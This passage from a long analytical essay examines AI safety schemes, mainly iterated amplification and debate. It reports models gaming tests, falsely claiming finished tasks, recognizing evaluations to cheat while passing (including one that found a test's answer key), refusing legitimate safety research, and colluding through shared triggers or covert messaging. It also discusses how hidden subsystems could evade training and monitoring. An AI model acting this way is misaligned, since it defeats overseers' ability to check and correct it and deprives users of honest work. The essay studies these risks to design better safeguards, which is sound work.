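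The model could also contain a hidden part with goals of its own. This part could imitate people during training so that training left it alone, then act on its goals once the model was in use. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar danger in models trained by reward. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training the hidden part would have only one useful job, approving the output of the part that imitates people. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should gradually replace the hidden part with something simpler. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument", partly because it depends on how the network is built and is less straightforward if the two parts share parameters.

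Their argument gives some reason to prefer workers trained by imitation to workers trained for long-term success, which Cohen and Hutter consider much more dangerous. It is less reassuring for the city council, because people do sometimes mislead councils, and a faithful imitation of the wrong person could do the same. An imitator that is good on average might also behave badly on a rare question, which is the kind of failure Christiano wanted overseers to look for.

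The argument also weakens as iterated amplification proceeds. Its strongest evidence is that no human has ever behaved the way people fear, but only the earliest models imitate individual humans. Later ones imitate whole trees of models. By the third round of the earlier calculation, each answer reflects two weeks of work by more than a thousand workers, and human history has no comparable record of how such a group behaves.

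## Guessing the whole task from one small piece

A worker who sees only a small part of a task may guess the rest. "Add these five costs" could come from almost any office work. But a worker who reads "Is clause 14 enforceable against the city?" learns that a city has signed or may sign a contract, and that somebody cares whether a court would hold the city to that clause.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a question gives away. Let T be a possible parent task and S the sub-question. Then

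P(T | S) = P(T) × P(S | T) / P(S).

Here P(T) is the probability the worker assigned to task T before reading anything, P(S | T) is the chance that T produces the sub-question S, and P(S) is the chance that a task picked at random does. The worker learns a lot about whether its task is part of T if T produces S much more often than other tasks do.

Suppose the worker considers 10,000 tasks equally likely. Half of them involve adding five costs, and four involve asking about clause 14. Reading the request to add costs raises the probability of the council's task from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, while reading the question about clause 14 raises it to 1 in 4. The first has given the worker one bit of information about the task, and the second about 11. (Christiano's 1/(2N) condition also favours sub-questions whose parents are hard to guess, so the question about clause 14 does badly by that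 standard too.)

A rough guess at the task may be enough for a worker to cause trouble, but sometimes the worker needs the details. The four tasks might be signing the contract, renewing it, leaving it and suing the company. A false claim that clause 14 is unenforceable could encourage a city to sign, but it could also encourage a city that has already signed to stop paying. A worker who wants to help the company has to know whether the city has signed.

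Designers have reason to want workers who are bad at guessing the purpose of a job, because a worker who can infer it can choose when to cheat. But they also have reason to want workers who guess well, since otherwise the workers can't notice when the purpose is harmful.

### What a word count misses

Even a very short input can reveal a lot. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at a nasty intersection on the way to work, waiting for a hook turn. The comment is 18 words long, which would just fit within the looser of the two input limits Christiano considered. GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual kind of turn. If the writer had said "right turn" instead, the comment would have been just as long but revealed almost nothing about the city.

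Sub-questions contain similar clues. The words "against the city" suggest that the asker either represents the city or is thinking of suing it. Five costs with labels such as "chlorine" and "sludge disposal" suggest a water plant, and legal phrasing suggests that the asker is a lawyer. The order of questions can also be a clue. If one worker receives questions about yearly fees, energy prices and early exit in the same turn, the sequence suggests a long utility contract, although no single question does. Bits of information from independent clues add up, so three questions that each reveal four bits can together identify one task out of about 4,000.

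Pointers hide some of this, since "Is [a] enforceable against [b]?" reveals much less than the original question. But a worker who holds a pointer to the contract can ask somebody else what [a] is about. Staab and colleagues tested a GPT-4 chatbot that used ordinary-looking conversation to find out a person's location, age and sex. Another copy of GPT-4 played the person and had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot guessed right 59 per cent of the time. Designers would therefore have to restrict what workers may ask as well as what they receive.

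In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, or about 11 per person. They read the profiles and recorded facts such as location, age and income wherever they could infer them. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5 per cent of the labels they were reasonably sure of. The researchers could label only about two of the eight facts per person with that much confidence, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 could guess 85 per cent of facts about anyone.

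They then ran the comments through commercial software that removes names, places, organizations and dates. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from 86 to 55 per cent. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent on the facts that people had found easiest to spot, but only from 69 to 62 per cent on the hardest, of which there were few. The software had removed the obvious clues and left many of the subtle ones. Replacing nouns with pointers could have the same weakness.

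Later systems can work out a person's name from such clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly. It also seems to have identified nine of 33 scientists, each from a single interview about their work, although the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

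These results apply only partly to the tree. The agent worked from summaries of whole posting histories or interviews, and it could search the web. A worker with ten words and no web access has far less information and would depend on what it learned in training. The 2023 result on single profiles is a little closer to the worker's situation, but 11 comments are still much more than a low-bandwidth worker would see. The hook-turn comment shows that a very short text can reveal its subject, but nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary sub-questions do.

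### Telling a test from real work

A worker that wants to cheat has to know whether anybody will check its answers. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions in the tree are tests with known answers, and a worker cheats on 100 questions. If the worker can't recognize the tests, its chance of avoiding all of them is about 0.6 per cent. If it can recognize nine tests out of ten and answers those honestly, the chance rises to about 59 per cent.

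Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell apart 746 transcripts, 413 from tests of AI models and 333 from real use. After reading a transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether somebody was likely to use the output or to score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the test higher 89 per cent of the time. The weakest models did so 76 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The work built on a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, where the best results were 83 per cent overall and 95 per cent for transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools.

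In one transcript, the task was to build a financial spreadsheet, and the instructions included the sentence "We will also grade your final message". When asked whether the transcript came from a test, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated that one sentence as decisive evidence that it did. GPT-5.4 answered that the request looked like ordinary business work, which can also include a review. A designer who wants to hide a test therefore can't assume that every model will react to the same words.

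Style also affected the models' judgements. When Li and colleagues compared real coding conversations, the models were more likely to mistake them for tests if a GPT or Gemini model had written the replies than if Claude Opus 4.5 had. They also ran an experiment in which they kept only the user's first message and had each model reply to it before judging the exchange. With so little context, between 39 and 49 per cent of the answers pointed to a test, depending on where the messages came from, although every message came from real use. Such mistakes would help the council, because a model that would otherwise cheat will behave well on real work if it thinks the work is a test.

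That last experiment comes closest to a worker's position in the tree, but it included no tests, so it can't show how well models recognize a test from a single message. The main experiment mixed short questions and answers with long coding sessions. Li and colleagues also asked the models outright whether they were looking at a test, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

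### When the question gives the test away

The UK AI Security Institute tried to remove the clues that a session is a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) recorded how the institute's staff used the coding assistant Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and had another model simulate users and tools for the same tasks in a test environment. They then showed models one real session and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

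But the models could still pick out the tests that gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Their explanations often mentioned the sensitive situation and high stakes. The simulated users and tools looked real enough, but the task was unusual. All of this involved long coding sessions, so it provides no direct evidence about ten-word questions.

Even so, the first result suggests that small inputs make it easier to test a worker without its noticing. "Add these five costs" looks the same whether or not somebody already knows the total, so designers can use ordinary sub-questions as tests. The second result suggests that this stops working when designers want to learn whether a worker would take a rare opportunity to do serious damage. They have to offer it such an opportunity, and a question that does so will stand out.

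Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is how often a model behaves in some way under test-like conditions and P_D is how often it does so under conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the differential is minus 20 percentage points. It would then scheme in 25 per cent of real cases, and a developer who had promised to keep the rate below 10 per cent would wrongly believe that the model had passed. More runs of the same test wouldn't reveal the problem.

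The numbers in that example are invented, but Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe real cases. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a question from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The question wasn't labelled as a test, but the model noticed that it was oddly specific and combined many conditions. From this, the model guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

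Models may also recognize a test without mentioning it. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a well-known programming test, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations whose users had agreed to the research. Overseers who can read a model's internal values might be able to use such signs. One alignment researcher has argued that it is easier to notice that a system is thinking about people at all than to tell whether it is trying to help or manipulate them. Any sign that a worker adding five costs was thinking about city councils would be suspicious, because its task gives it no reason to. The same sign would mean little in the worker on question 8, which has good reasons to think about people because it has to judge whether the company can keep its promises.

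### A worker who doesn't know what it is helping with

A worker who can guess the purpose of a job can refuse to do it. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with AI safety research, and that the aim of the research affected refusals more than other features of the scenario did. The models objected, for instance, to making models less inclined to preserve themselves. Outside the tests, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text describing the institute's test scenarios, and it refused because the research involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities.

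The formatting job was harmless in itself. If the researcher had replaced the scenarios with pointers, Sonnet 4.5 would probably have done the work, which would have been better here because the research was legitimate. But pointers would have hidden a bad purpose equally well. People with a harmful aim can use workers' ignorance to get work done that nobody would agree to do as a whole, by dividing it up.

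Telling workers the purpose doesn't fully solve this. In another case, Sonnet 4.5 at first refused to help change transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It agreed after a researcher added a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered, but the early version of Opus 4.5 still refused. The researcher's explanation was honest, but someone with bad intentions could write an equally persuasive one. A separate reviewer could compare the whole request with the pieces that workers receive, but reading such a large input would expose the reviewer to the attacks that small inputs are supposed to keep out.

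### Answering "42"

Workers who know the purpose and mean well might still not answer the question. In an online discussion of HCH, a commenter imagined asking "What is the capital of France?" to a person who knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. A good person would reply "42", and a tree of faithful copies would do the same, failing at its assigned task because its workers were good.

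The commenter thought the most likely practical case was a badly chosen question. Suppose the council asks about the water contract, and the tree concludes that lead pipes in the city's schools matter a thousand times as much. Workers who care about the city might use their answer to write about the pipes instead. The commenter pointed out that people who want HCH to act as an obedient tool can't also rely on its workers to do whatever a good person would do.

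The essay's author replied that an obedient research assistant would be good enough for a first system, even if people sometimes asked it poor questions, because it could help them design a better one. The commenter agreed that such an assistant would be useful but saw no argument that iterated amplification would produce one. The usual argument for amplification's safety is that its workers imitate a person. If they are supposed to stick to the question when the person wouldn't, their safety needs another explanation. A filter that rejected off-topic answers wouldn't change the workers' goals, and they might try to convey "42" through the answers it allowed.

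The example is less troubling if workers can write more than one word. A worker could answer "Paris" and openly add a warning, as Christiano's corrigible worker presumably would. The council would want the worker on question 4 to mention the 40 million dollars it would owe for leaving early, even though nobody asked. It wouldn't want the worker on question 9 to invent filter failures because he was convinced that the contract would ruin the city. Both workers would be considering the city's interests beyond their own question, but only the first would leave the decision to the council. Open warnings also create a problem, because readers have to tell them apart from the urgent messages that spread through a tree by being persuasive.

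Small inputs make such departures less likely. A worker who sees only "Add these five costs" doesn't know of any larger aim and will probably just add them. But the tree also needs workers who divide questions and combine answers, and they have to know more about the task. The worker at the top reads the council's whole question and writes the reply, and so has both the most influence over the answer and the most reason to change it.

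## Whether a catastrophe needs a sophisticated step

The worker at the top of the tree could ruin the council's decision by writing "sign" where the evidence supports "don't sign". That takes a second and no planning. The local-computation argument holds that workers are safe because they can't take sophisticated steps, so it also needs the premise that a tree can't do great harm unless some worker in it takes such a step. The premise is false if one simple lie can do the harm, if many copies of a worker can do it by following the same simple rule, or if the sophistication can come from how the workers are combined.

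### One false answer

Suppose a city council will sign a water contract only if clause 14 caps the fees, and the worker checking that clause has to answer yes or no. The clause contains no cap. If the worker falsely answers "yes", the council signs a contract that binds the city for twenty years.

The lie could also come from further down. If the worker on question 3 reports that a "change in circumstances" means a war or a natural disaster, and not a rise in energy prices, the honest worker on clause 14 will conclude that the company can hardly ever raise its fees, and every worker above will repeat this in good faith.

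Other workers have much less influence. Suppose the company would charge 20 million dollars a year, or 400 million in total, and the city could run the plant itself for 380 million. The worker on question 7 can make the contract look cheaper by overstating the city's costs by 6 per cent. A worker who reads out the fee for a single year could at most make the two totals equal, by reporting that the company charges nothing that year.

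A rough formula for the expected harm from a false answer is

p × (1 − c) × h,

where p is the chance that the answer changes the tree's reply, c is the chance that somebody catches the error before anyone acts on the reply, and h is the damage that a wrong reply would do. A short turn doesn't reduce p or h. It may raise c, because a hurried lie is easier to catch.

The damage depends on what the reply controls. The council can show the tree's advice to a lawyer and hold a public hearing before it votes. But suppose the city also uses a tree to run the water plant. Every minute a worker answers the question "Is the chlorine level safe?", and a pump adjusts itself accordingly. A false "yes" takes no more skill here than it did on clause 14, but people may drink the water before anyone checks the records. An honest misreading of the gauge would do the same damage. Having people review the tree's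 answers before the pump acts on them would probably protect the city more than cutting the worker's turn from fifteen minutes to five.

Designers can find the answers that matter most by changing each one in turn and rerunning the workers above it. In the small tree this takes ten trials, plus another 45 if they also test every pair. They can then concentrate their checks on the decisive answers. A cap on fees is easy to check, because the designers can require the worker to quote the sentence that sets it, and somebody else can compare the quotation with the contract. This would catch the false "yes" on clause 14, but not a worker who quotes a real cap and leaves out a later clause that cancels it. For question 8, whether the company can do what it promises, the worker has no sentence to quote, and the city might not discover a false "yes" until years after signing.

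### A rule that every copy follows

One false answer may look odd beside a dozen honest ones, so a careful saboteur would want several false answers that support each other. People usually have to talk to coordinate such answers, but identical workers can do it without communicating.

Suppose every copy follows the rule "cheat when C holds", where C is some condition that a worker can notice in its input. For example, let C be the appearance of the water company's name, Northwater, and let cheating mean giving whichever answer favours the company. The copy on clause 14 sees the name and reports a cap. The copy on question 7 sees it and raises its estimate of the city's costs, and the copy on question 8 says that Northwater can keep its promises. The three answers are consistent with one another, although no copy knows what the others were asked.

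Each copy could plan such a lie only by working out what the others were going to say and choosing an answer to match. Following the rule is easier, because a copy only has to recognize a name and respond, which a simple spam filter can do. A time limit that rules out planning would still let the copies follow the rule.

Failures caused by a shared rule are far more dangerous than independent failures at the same rate. Suppose the council goes wrong only if three particular workers all give false answers, and each worker does so in one decision out of a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion decisions. If they share a rule whose condition holds for one decision in a thousand, all three fail together whenever it holds, a million times as often. A designer who tested single workers on random questions would measure the same failure rate in both cases.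 A vote among copies wouldn't catch the shared rule either, because the copies would all give the same false answer.

Small inputs limit which conditions a rule can use. A worker that sees only a fragment may not be able to tell that the council is about to sign. It can easily tell that a question asks for a yes or no, but ordinary tests would soon expose a rule with such a common trigger. The most worrying trigger is one that is rare but visible in a few words, such as a company's name. Pointers can hide the name from most workers, but whoever looks up the company's record has to see it.

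A learned worker could acquire a rule like this without anybody intending it. If the people who rate its work can't tell whether a job is finished, training will favour reporting success whenever the reader can't check. Distillation then gives every copy the same habit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. These are tendencies and not strict rules, but falsely saying that a task is done is about as simple as a lie can be. Somebody who tampered with the training data could also plant a trigger deliberately.

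A hundred well-meaning people are unlikely to adopt the same harmful rule. Each would have to arrive at it separately, or they would have to agree on it, in which case any of them could object or report the others. They may well share milder bad habits, such as telling the boss that a late job is nearly finished, as plenty of decent employees do. HCH is more exposed to shared bad habits than a group of different people, because every worker has the habits of the same person.

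Designers who want to stop workers from coordinating in the ordinary way also have to make sure that the workers are actually separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Those agents worked through extremely long runs, however, and were nothing like brief workers.

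### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky once pressed Christiano to describe the tree before training compressed it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around each other's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky named this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment, and recalled that Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

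The person in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that the whole room fails to understand it. Similarly, a bureaucracy might be working towards something harmful even if none of its members is. Yudkowsky based his original objection to Christiano on this argument, because he usually thinks of an agent's alignment as applying to what the agent understands.

To find the most convincing summary of the water contract, some workers could write about a million versions, and each of the other workers could compare two and pass on the one that reads better. After twenty rounds, one version is left, although nobody has compared more than two summaries or thought for more than a few minutes.

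Yudkowsky feared a smarter version of this search. He imagined workers of below-average intelligence who live for a day, and a much smarter process that optimizes its answers for their approval. He expected the process to "hack" the workers by default, because people aren't secure systems.

Short turns can't prevent such searches, because every worker who compared two summaries stayed well within the time limit. Somebody has to arrange the work so that the searches don't occur, or at least recognize them when they do.

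### Two innocent questions

Christiano's two questions, "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?", start a search that is less obvious than the one started by a million summaries. In the water case, these questions led an honest tree to recommend signing before the public hearing.

A small calculation shows where it goes wrong. Suppose the workers think there is a 70 per cent chance that the council cares most about low costs and a 30 per cent chance that it cares most about public control of its water. Signing is worth 10 points if the council wants low costs and minus 40 if it wants control. Not signing is worth zero either way, and asking the council first subtracts one point.

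- If the answer to the first question is simply "low costs", signing at once scores 10 and asking first scores 9. The tree signs without asking.
- If the workers remember that they may have misjudged the council, signing at once has an expected value of minus 5. Asking first, and signing only if the council wants low costs, is worth 6. The tree asks.

In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai said he had assumed that any sensible description of the user's values would include this uncertainty. Christiano replied that the workers also have to keep in mind that the values are supposed to be the *user's*. Otherwise they could treat the 70–30 mixture as the goal itself. Signing would then score minus 5 and not signing would score zero. No reply from the council could change a fixed goal, so the tree would turn the contract down without consulting anyone.

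Saunders suggested that the danger arises when the workers who answer the second question understand the user better than those who answered the first. The second group could then foresee that telling the council about the goal would lead it to object, which would lower their score. He asked whether the questions would be acceptable if the workers used the same picture of the user for both, or if they optimized only mildly. Christiano thought the second question was "just not a good question to be asking" and would never be reliably corrigible, however good the picture or mild the optimization.

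Christiano also gave the everyday example of making toast. A worker should ask for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, rather than just the fastest way, or ask for the pros and cons of each method along with the method. Similarly, a worker who wants to know how the council could approve the contract quickly would have to ask what each shortcut takes away from the council. Christiano expected this caution to require a larger tree for the same performance, but hoped it would add little to the computation needed to run the trained model.

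The people in the tree therefore have to learn which questions to avoid. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably do this already. But he wrote that, realistically, he expected it to go well only because he expected progress on the theory of what makes a system incorrigible. He also admitted he didn't know exactly what a worker should do to stay corrigible.

Dai found it odd to call the person aligned and the resulting AI unaligned, when the person might do the same thing through the same misunderstanding if given long enough. Christiano answered that a long computation can be unaligned even when the person carrying it out is aligned. He thought the solution was either to require more than alignment from each worker or to change how the tree combines them. Neither he nor Dai could say what the extra requirement would be. Until somebody can, the premise that combining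 workers adds no problematic optimization remains a hope about the design. The limits on time and input do little to support that premise, since both of Christiano's questions are short and take seconds to write.

### True answers that add up to a false one

A tree can also reach a disastrous conclusion even when every worker's answer is correct and no part of the tree is searching for anything harmful. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe how this could happen in AI safety research. If ten papers each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident that the system isn't scheming.

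The error can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of scheming, and that each paper's result is four times as likely if the system is not scheming. Ten independent results would put the odds against scheming at about a million to one. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and a scheming system would in that case pass each test as easily as an honest one, the odds are only about 20 to one.

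Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for dividing up difficult judgements, including iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine such answers. Small inputs probably make this harder, because a worker who judges one paper can't see that nine others depend on the same assumption. In the water tree, the workers judging cost and those judging the company's reliability might both rely on its forecast of energy prices, and only somebody who saw both pieces of work would notice.

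They also point out that some pieces require judgement, such as deciding how relevant a particular experiment is. Dividing the work still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

### Whether the danger lies in the work

Some work may be dangerous no matter how people divide it. In September 2021, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether AI systems could help solve the alignment problem before they could take over the world. Ngo thought that a system trained to answer questions or prove theorems might come to understand things much better than humans do without acquiring goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, even if the system's designers call its task intellectual. He compared Ngo's hope to building a machine that drives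 red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky put the point more sharply that November in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a record of discussions with the safety researcher Rohin Shah. He wrote that AI systems that do better alignment research are dangerous because of "the lethally powerful work they are doing", not because of how they do it. If he is right, the length of each worker's turn hardly matters. A tree that can design a powerful new AI has the abilities needed to design a harmful one, even if no single worker has them.

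In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo (2021) expected AI systems to surpass humans at programming and many kinds of scientific research while remaining much less general than people had assumed such work would require. He thought most of the risk came from systems trained by trial and error on open-ended goals, and that iterated amplification would reduce it by making training on bounded tasks more powerful. Yudkowsky commented that he could agree with this if it meant that all of the safety came from the tasks being bounded. He gave iterated amplification no credit because he doubted it would exist before the world ended.

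The two men disagreed less about modest tasks. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, but not with one that designed microscopic machines. He would presumably not worry about a water contract. He challenged anyone who hoped to rely on question-answering systems to name a limited set of questions that would be enough to save the world without requiring dangerously general abilities.

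Shah defended something close to the premise that causing great harm requires great cleverness. He argued that if a system only proposes plans and people carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for those people to see that it would. This is plausible when they can follow the plan and refuse to continue. It is much less reassuring when nobody could check the plan, as with the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, which contains megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms.

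Christiano had faced a similar objection in 2017. He agreed people would be doomed if they dealt directly with an arbitrarily powerful black box. But he hoped they would never have to, because an already aligned system with an IQ of 199 could help them train one with an IQ of 200. Buck Shlegeris guessed Yudkowsky would reply that nobody was likely to have the aligned system with an IQ of 199.

Recent experiments show that AI agents can do some useful alignment research on tasks with clear measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one known fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, and improved models' scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the models' general abilities. This supports Ngo up to a point, but Yudkowsky had never doubted that AI could help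 with modest tasks. He distinguished an AI that reviews the literature, which he considered safe and too weak to matter, from one that provides a complete method for building a safe superintelligence. Fixing known faults against a benchmark is much closer to reviewing the literature.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes a position between the two. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and hopes that doing a lot of it would help them automate the rest safely. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful about the last step, because somebody must eventually judge from all this research whether a new system is safe. People can't test that judgement by releasing the system, since they might discover their mistake too late.

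## Small tasks compared with adversarial debate as a source of safety

A critic as capable as the adviser might find a mistake before anyone acts on it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with such critics. Two strong models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which model said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, but neither model has to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

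Suppose Alice tells the council to sign the water contract because clause 14 caps the fees. Bob replies that the clause contains no cap, so Alice has to quote the sentence that sets one. She can't, and a judge can see this without reading the rest of the contract.

The tree of brief workers had ten sub-questions to answer, while this debate followed one line of argument through them. The judge can infer something about the rest from that line only if both models picked their best arguments, because Bob would then have used any stronger objection than clause 14.

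### Narrowing a dispute to one pixel

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a version of the picture game that Christiano had tried three times. Two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. The debaters can write whatever they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each may reveal one pixel during the whole game, and nobody can lie about a revealed pixel. A game might go like this:

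1. Alice says truthfully that the picture shows a cat, and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye.
2. Bob has claimed that it's a dog, so he can't admit to a cat's eye. He says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it.
3. Alice draws a thin rectangle and answers that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of it.
4. They continue until they disagree about one pixel and Bob has no plausible story left. Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

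The players rarely need to reveal a pixel. If Alice lies about a colour, Bob can expose her by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't, he concedes that she is right. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the players knew the game, but their tests were only informal.

They ran a more careful test with software on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the six pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy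 from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

Before each move, a player simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, looking for the pixel most likely to convince it. A tree of brief workers is supposed to contain no such search for convincing messages. In the debate, the two players' searches largely cancelled each other out, and the truth gave one side an advantage.

That advantage depended on the rules. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4 per cent. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits. For example, the liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, because the players could reveal only pixels in the pen stroke and the honest player couldn't show the judge that part of the 8 was missing.

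### What the proof assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about how much a weak judge can learn from a debate. Let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after statements x₀, x₁ and so on. Alice can beat any opponent if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, she has an opening statement that lets her answer whatever Bob replies, then answer whatever he replies to that, and so on to the end.

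If the judge's thinking time and the number of statements grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge working alone could solve only problems that can be solved quickly. By checking a single model's answers, the judge could also solve problems whose solutions are easy to check.

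For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below about a billion. She also has to give the count for the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After 30 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and finding out could be as hard as counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

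In theory, amplification can solve any problem in PSPACE, as debate can, if the depth of its question tree is limited in the same way. The theory gives little reason to prefer one scheme to the other, so the choice depends more on how each could fail.

### Keeping optimizers out or setting them against each other

Amplification tries to keep problematic optimization out of every step, whereas debate trains each model to win and relies on its opponent to stop it from winning dishonestly. Debate can therefore use models that do a lot in one fast step, as long as the opponent can do as much. If one debater is much stronger, it may tell lies the other can't refute. Using the same model for both sides keeps them evenly matched.

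A worker in the tree and a judge in a debate each see a small piece of the problem. A cooperative worker normally chooses the piece in the tree, but in debate a model chooses it to make the judge rule in its favour. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to take control of a person's mind, and expected that if one debater, Alice, tried to do it over many sentences, her opponent, Bob, could warn the judge. But ten statements of ten words each come to about 500 bits, and Christiano already felt unsafe at 100, so by his standard the judge must rely mostly on Bob for protection.

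The two schemes also respond differently to a corrupted participant. In a tree, a worker who falsely reports a cap on fees can mislead every honest worker above. Debate is designed to handle dishonest debaters, and Bob earns a reward for exposing the false cap. But no opponent is rewarded for exposing the judge's mistakes, and if the judge has a weakness, both debaters learn to exploit it.

There may also be no opponent to challenge the answer when the council asks its question. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, developers can use a model's first answer without holding the debate. The model's honesty then depends on what it learned, as with a distilled model.

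A persuasive falsehood is harder to counter if the judge already believes it, because Bob's reply may rest on facts that both models accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote among several. Workers in a tree can also accept a false argument that people find compelling, but somebody first has to write it or come across it. Debate rewards models for finding such arguments, so if some falsehood beats every true reply, training will tend to produce it, whereas the workers in a tree might never encounter it.

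Debate offers a clearer defence against collusion than a tree does. Copies in a tree can all favour the water company whenever they see its name, without communicating. If two debaters did this, one of them would be giving up a game it could have won by pointing out the other's lie. Training should therefore discourage this behaviour, provided that the company's name or something like it comes up in training and the judge understands the objection. Rewarding both models for being honest would remove this protection, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

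Some risks of collusion remain. A model that broke into the debate software could change the rules so that both sides always won. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same flaw. Training might also cycle, with both models becoming honest and forgetting how to catch lies, so that whichever starts lying again first wins. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal values, which would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, although the debater who found a lie would still have to convince the judge.

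### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a different weakness in experiments on physics problems, where human debaters argued before judges who knew less physics. The first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

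Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous words whose meaning they settled later. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop both. Under one new rule, a debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when it made a statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit what came later. In debates between humans, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part could take the copy's place.

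Barnes and Christiano had no solution for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress towards factoring the number, which is far too hard.

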